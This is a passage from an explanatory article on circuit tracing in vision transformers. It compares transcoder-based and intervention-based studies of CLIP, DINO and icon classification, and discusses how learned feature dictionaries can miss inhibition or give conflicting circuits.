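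If the wheel feature had an activation of 1.2, the zebra feature's input would be −0.2 and the zebra feature would be inactive. Many circuit diagrams include only active features, so they would leave out both the zebra feature and the inhibition that turned it off. Even a method that keeps negative edges can therefore miss inhibition that turns a feature off completely.

### What the arithmetic holds fixed

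The formula covers the direct route from one feature to another at the same position. Information can reach a different patch only through attention. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) include such routes in their circuits for Gemma 3, a model that answers questions about pictures. They fix the attention pattern (how much each position takes from every other) at its value for a given picture, so the weight of an edge through attention applies only to that picture.

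This leaves the attention pattern unexplained. If the wheels draw attention away from the stripes, less information about the stripes reaches the class token. The circuit will then show a weak edge from stripes and no edge from wheels, even though the wheels weakened the stripes edge.

Normalization causes a similar problem. Before each MLP, the network divides the running sum by a measure of how spread out its entries are. A strong feature can increase the spread and so shrink the contributions of all the others, but this effect doesn't show up as negative edges because the formula treats the divisor as a constant.

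The transcoder can also create competition that isn't in the network. A common choice for φ keeps only the k largest activations, so a feature's activation can drop to zero just because others become larger.

The transcoder's output, ŷ, differs from the MLP's, so Yang and colleagues add the difference, MLP(x) − ŷ, to the circuit as an "error node". This node can't be interpreted as a feature, and according to the Alignment Forum post *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, error nodes in language models often carry a considerable share of the causal influence. Yang and colleagues remove the edges with the smallest absolute values, so strong negative edges remain.

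### Replacing the MLPs of CLIP

If transcoders imitate a network's MLPs well, the network should still classify pictures correctly when they replace the MLPs. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two CLIP vision transformers, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, whose patches are 32 and 16 pixels wide.

An ordinary transcoder contributes only to the output of its own layer. A cross-layer transcoder also has a separate decoder for every later layer, so the approximate output of the MLP in layer j is

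ŷⱼ = z₁W(1→j) + z₂W(2→j) + … + zⱼW(j→j).

The 12 layers require 12 encoders and 78 decoders, all trained together. Each layer has 12,288 features, 16 times the number of entries in the running sum. The version reported here keeps only the 128 largest positive activations at each position. The researchers trained separate transcoders on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-100 (100 ImageNet classes) and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The transcoders captured about 90% of the variance in the MLP outputs of ViT-B/32 and about 94% in ViT-B/16.

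CLIP classifies without training on the classes in question (zero-shot). It compares the final state of the class token with a numerical representation of each class name and picks the closest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after replacement:

| Network and pictures | Original | Class token only, all layers | All positions, last five layers | All positions, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
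| ViT-B/32, CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 61.74 | 62.08 | 51.12 |
| ViT-B/32, COCO | 43.12 | 43.36 | 43.10 | 39.12 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 80.86 | 80.44 | 68.90 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 65.97 | 65.92 | 65.56 | 58.82 |
| ViT-B/16, COCO | 43.56 | 43.62 | 43.58 | 42.08 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-100 | 84.34 | 84.02 | 84.32 | 80.94 |

Replacing the MLP computations with a transcoder for the class token alone hardly changes accuracy, but this is an easy test. ViT-B/32 splits a 224×224-pixel image into 49 patches and adds a class token, so the transcoder replaces only one in 50 MLP computations. The original MLPs still process every patch, and attention passes their results to the class token.

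Using transcoders at every layer is much harder, because each layer's errors change the input to the next. The transcoders were trained on states from the intact network, so their training didn't include inputs distorted by earlier transcoders' errors. In ViT-B/32, accuracy falls by 10.5 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 11.5 on ImageNet-100, so a circuit traced from early patches to the answer describes a network noticeably different from the original.

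Some of the changes also don't show up in accuracy. On CIFAR-100, replacing the class token's MLP computations in every layer of ViT-B/32 changed 10.4% of the answers, although accuracy stayed the same. Replacing the patches' MLP computations changed 35.2%.

Ordinary transcoders did slightly better than cross-layer ones in ViT-B/32 when both replaced everything, scoring 53.89% on CIFAR-100 and 70.10% on ImageNet-100. The cross-layer version is useful mainly because it splits a late output into contributions from each layer.

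### Splitting a late output by layer

If cᵢ is the contribution of layer i's features to the output ŷ of a later MLP, Chatzoudis and colleagues give that layer the score

(cᵢ · ŷ) / ‖ŷ‖²,

averaged over positions and pictures. The scores for one output add up to 1. An invented output of (4, 0) shows how a score can be negative:

| Source | Contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | (3, 1) | 0.75 |
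| Layer 2 | (2, 0) | 0.50 |
| Layer 3 | (−1, −1) | −0.25 |

Layer 3 opposes the combined output. Layers 1 and 3 also cancel in the second entry, but the scores don't reflect this because the final output is zero there.

For patches, most of each output came from features in the same layer. For the class token, the contributions were spread over many layers, and some early layers contributed as much as the last one. The cross-layer decoder summarises the path from an early layer to the last MLP as a single direct step. But in the original network, that MLP receives only the current state of the class token, and attention and other MLPs may have transformed the early features many times along the way.

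To test the scores, the researchers changed only the last MLP's output in ViT-B/32. They ranked the source layers separately for each picture and removed the top one, or kept only the top four. These are the accuracies when they did this at every position:

| Pictures | All contributions | Without the top layer | Only the top four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.31 | 59.68 | 59.96 |
| COCO | 43.26 | 42.98 | 43.02 |
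| ImageNet-100 | 80.54 | 74.94 | 80.56 |

The ImageNet-100 result supports the scores, but on CIFAR-100, keeping only four layers lowered performance almost as much as removing one, and on COCO neither change made much difference. Comparisons with randomly chosen layers would show how much the ranking matters. The rest of the running sum stayed intact, so the test covers the last MLP's output, not the whole final state.

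The study reports signed scores for layers but no edges between individual features. Each score compares a layer with the MLP's total output, so a negative score doesn't mean that the layer opposes a class.

### Edges that apply to every picture

The fixed weights in a cross-layer transcoder make it possible to draw a circuit without choosing a picture. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, did this for CLIP, a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, and DINO, a transformer trained without labels. Some large weights connected features that are rarely active together, as expected from interference. They therefore multiplied each weight by the share of cases in which both features are active:

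adjusted weight = P(s and t both active) × weight from s to t.

To test these weights, they found the ten earlier features most strongly connected to each of 50 ImageNet classes and replaced those features' activations with averages. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%. When they chose the features by the unadjusted weights or by joint activity alone, it fell only to 48% and 50%, respectively. Replacing random features raised accuracy to 66%, so differences of a few points may mean little.

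The adjustment is a poor way to look for inhibition. If a wheel feature always suppresses a zebra feature, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight between them is zero. The adjusted weight is also zero when there is interference between features that never occur together. Chen and colleagues don't report which of their edges are negative.

### From fire to "angry"

An icon can't show anger directly, but it can show a red face or a fire. Using one thing to stand for something related to it is called metonymy. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision transformers recognise abstract concepts through related concrete features.

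They collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract concepts and traced circuits for 3,000 of the icons. A third of these had no text naming the concept, a third consisted mainly of such text, and a third combined it with pictures. The main network was an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, which picked the right concept for 74.3% of the icons. Its transcoders have 49,152 features per layer, of which 1,024 are active at each position. Replacing all 12 MLPs with transcoders lowered accuracy only to 72.9%. Chatzoudis and colleagues found a much larger loss, but on a different task and with an eighth as many active features. The running sum and each MLP output have only 768 entries, fewer than the 1,024 active features that describe each output.

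To find a circuit, Ding and colleagues work backwards from the concept's logit and keep only positive edges. They then calculate each feature's "MassFlow", its share of the credit for the answer. They give the logit a credit of 1 and divide it among the features that support it, in proportion to their edges, then divide each feature's share in the same way among the features that support that feature. Suppose a red face adds 6 to the logit for "angry", a fire adds 2, and a smile subtracts 5. The face gets 0.75, the fire gets 0.25, and the smile isn't in the circuit. The shares would be the same if the smile subtracted 50, because the method filters out inhibition completely.

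A language model listed the visible things in each icon, and the researchers labelled features by how well their activations matched these lists. On each icon, a feature could be labelled only with things present in that icon. A feature that responds to both red things and circles would therefore be labelled only "red" on an icon without circles, which makes polysemantic features seem to respond to fewer things than they do.

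In the resulting circuits, features for colours, lines and simple shapes received the most credit in every layer. The shares for objects, text and abstract concepts grew gradually with depth. Many paths went through object features, but for icons made of text there was often a separate path from strokes to letters. DINO, which doesn't learn from captions, relied much less on text features.

Three people also judged 300 strong links between a concrete feature and an abstract concept. Where most of them agreed, they found a specific relation in 74.6% of the links, compared with 22.9% of mismatched control pairs. They classified 45.6% of the real links as metonymic.

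For the intervention, the researchers added random noise to the features on the strongest paths. At the highest noise level, increasing the share of credit affected from 10% to 90% raised the average negative log-probability of the right concept by 1.45 to 3.40, equivalent to dividing the probability by about 4 to 30. Adding noise to the same number of random features outside the circuit raised the average negative log-probability by less than 0.006. The difference is large, but about 95% of the features are inactive on any given icon, so random features with similar activations would be a better control.

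The circuit wasn't enough by itself. When the researchers disrupted everything else, the logit stayed near the level it had without the circuit. Restoring the most active 3% of the outside features brought it back to 50% of its original value, and restoring 4% brought it back to 98%. If these are percentages of all the features outside the circuit, 4% is about 23,600 features, compared with an average of 162 in a circuit. That would include most of the features active on an icon. Restoring the same outside features didn't work with a random circuit in place of the real one, so the traced features seem necessary, but they leave out a large part of what the network uses.

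### A green traffic light classified as red

A circuit can also help explain a wrong answer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Visual Mind*, present the example of a green traffic light that a vision transformer classified as red. They use sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders and trace connections by intervention:

1. Train autoencoders on the network's activations and match their features to words.
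2. Run the network on a picture and encode the state after one layer as a list of features.
3. Set one feature to zero, decode the list, and run the next layer on the result.
4. Encode the new state and record how much each feature has dropped.

*Inside the Visual Mind* uses 64,000 pictures and a vocabulary of 16,000 concepts for this. The next layer recomputes its attention and normalization, so the measured effects include changes in both, which is an advantage over the transcoder formula. But like Kwon and colleagues, the researchers draw connections only for drops, so their circuits leave out inhibition.

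This is a serious gap for the traffic light. A circuit built only from drops can show what supported "red", but the answer also depends on what supported "green" and whether anything suppressed that support. Recording rises as well would take no extra runs of the network. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) uses nearly the same procedure on models of cell biology, keeps the sign of every change, and reports "inhibitory dominance".

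Li and colleagues also compared the features in correctly and wrongly classified pictures, using 1,900 failures from 38 classes. They sorted the causes into seven types, including colour bias, background shortcuts and confusing a part with the whole, such as a canoe classified as a paddle. Each type's share falls between 5.3% and 23.7%, which correspond to two and nine of the 38 classes. These comparisons show which features accompany mistakes, but other evidence is needed to show which features cause them.

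An edit to a picture of a waterbird on land provides such evidence for one mistake. The researchers changed the "tree" and "rock" features and left "bird" and "water" alone:

| Edit | Tree | Rock | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.53 | 2.46 | Landbird | 54% |
| Strengthen land features | 5.00 | 5.00 | Landbird | 94% |
| Remove land features | 0 | 0 | Waterbird | 89% |

If the confidences come from a softmax over two classes, removing the land features shifted the logit difference by about 2.3 towards "waterbird", and roughly doubling them shifted it by about 2.6 the other way, so the effect was close to proportional to the change in the features. Like Flovik's edit of the tower feature, this edit can't distinguish inhibition of one class from support for another.

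On the full set of such pictures, the paper reports a 48.2% improvement in accuracy for the group the model had classified least accurately. Chen and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, tried a similar correction with their cross-layer transcoder. They removed features that appeared in the circuit for land backgrounds or the circuit for water backgrounds, but not in both. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while removing random active features lowered it to 22%. With the sparse autoencoder in their comparison, accuracy reached only 53%. The setups may differ in other ways, but the success of such an edit seems to depend heavily on how the researchers obtained their features.

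### The same state, three circuits

This dependence is the main objection to circuits of learned features. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a network's activity can be broken down into sparse features in more than one way, so the mechanisms built from them are "underdetermined". Barez and colleagues reported that even a different random starting point can change the features.

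An invented example shows that even the signs can change. A red circle puts the network in the state (1, 1), and a later "stop sign" feature has the encoder vector (1, 1), so its input is 2. Three lists of features, often called dictionaries, reproduce this state exactly:

| Dictionary | Active features and decoder vectors | Edges to "stop sign" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red (1, 0), circle (0, 1) | +1, +1 | 2 |
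| B | Red circle (1, 1) | +2 | 2 |
| C | Road sign (1, 2), blank surface (0, −1) | +3, −1 | 2 |

Dictionary A describes two features that work together, B describes a single feature, and C describes excitation partly cancelled by inhibition. The network's state and the total are the same in all three cases.

Real dictionaries for CLIP transformers vary widely in size and sparsity. Chen and colleagues used 6,144 features with a sparsity setting of 35, Chatzoudis and colleagues used 12,288 with 128 active at each position, and Ding and colleagues used 49,152 with 1,024 active. Chen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries and more active features reproduced the MLPs better but made individual features harder to interpret. Chatzoudis and colleagues also tried three rules for keeping features active, which gave accuracies of 71.6%, 68.9% and 60.3% on ImageNet-100 with all positions and layers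 replaced in ViT-B/32.

Groups of features may be more stable than single ones. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained autoencoders can recover the same subspaces, or sets of possible combinations, even when their individual features differ. In the example, A and C both cover the whole two-dimensional space. If so, a claim about the combined effect of colour and shape would be safer than a claim about a "blank surface" feature.

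Another reply is that different methods find that features appear in a similar order. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, used sparse autoencoders to study 6,600 features from all layers and found a progression from simple patterns to meaningful objects. The circuits of Chen, Ding, Li and colleagues show a similar progression. This agreement supports general claims about the order of features, but not a particular edge or its sign.

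### What an intervention can settle

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing a feature in the original network, as in the edit that changed the classification from blue jay to nutcracker. They subtract the feature's contribution, a × d, from the running sum, then run the later layers with their original MLPs, attention and normalization. If the logit changes, that direction affects the output for that picture, however the researchers found it. Yang and colleagues ran their interventions on a version of the network with transcoders in place of the MLPs, so their results could partly reflect errors in the replacement.

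However, a successful intervention doesn't show that the dictionary is the right one. In the example, subtracting dictionary A's circle feature lowers the input to "stop sign" from 2 to 1, and subtracting dictionary C's blank-surface feature raises it to 3. Both dictionaries' predictions are correct, because the two tests change the same state in different directions. Hu and colleagues make a related distinction between causal relevance, which an intervention can establish, and causal role, which requires predictions that differ between competing explanations.

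New pictures can provide such predictions. Suppose a red square puts the network in the state (1, 0). This state is red without a circle in dictionary A, but one unit of road sign and two of blank surface in dictionary C. If C's labels were right, changing a circle to a square would therefore make the surface twice as blank. Editing the shape and the surface separately and measuring how the features respond could test this.

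Researchers can also test a negative edge by intervening on the network. If wheels inhibit the zebra feature, removing the wheel direction from the original network should raise the zebra feature's input. Researchers can calculate that input from the real running sum without replacing any MLP. A second test would subtract the wheel direction from that input alone. If the two increases differ, part of the effect goes through attention, normalization or other features. A lack of increase in the first test would be weaker evidence against inhibition than an increase would be for it, because a backup elsewhere in the network may have compensated.
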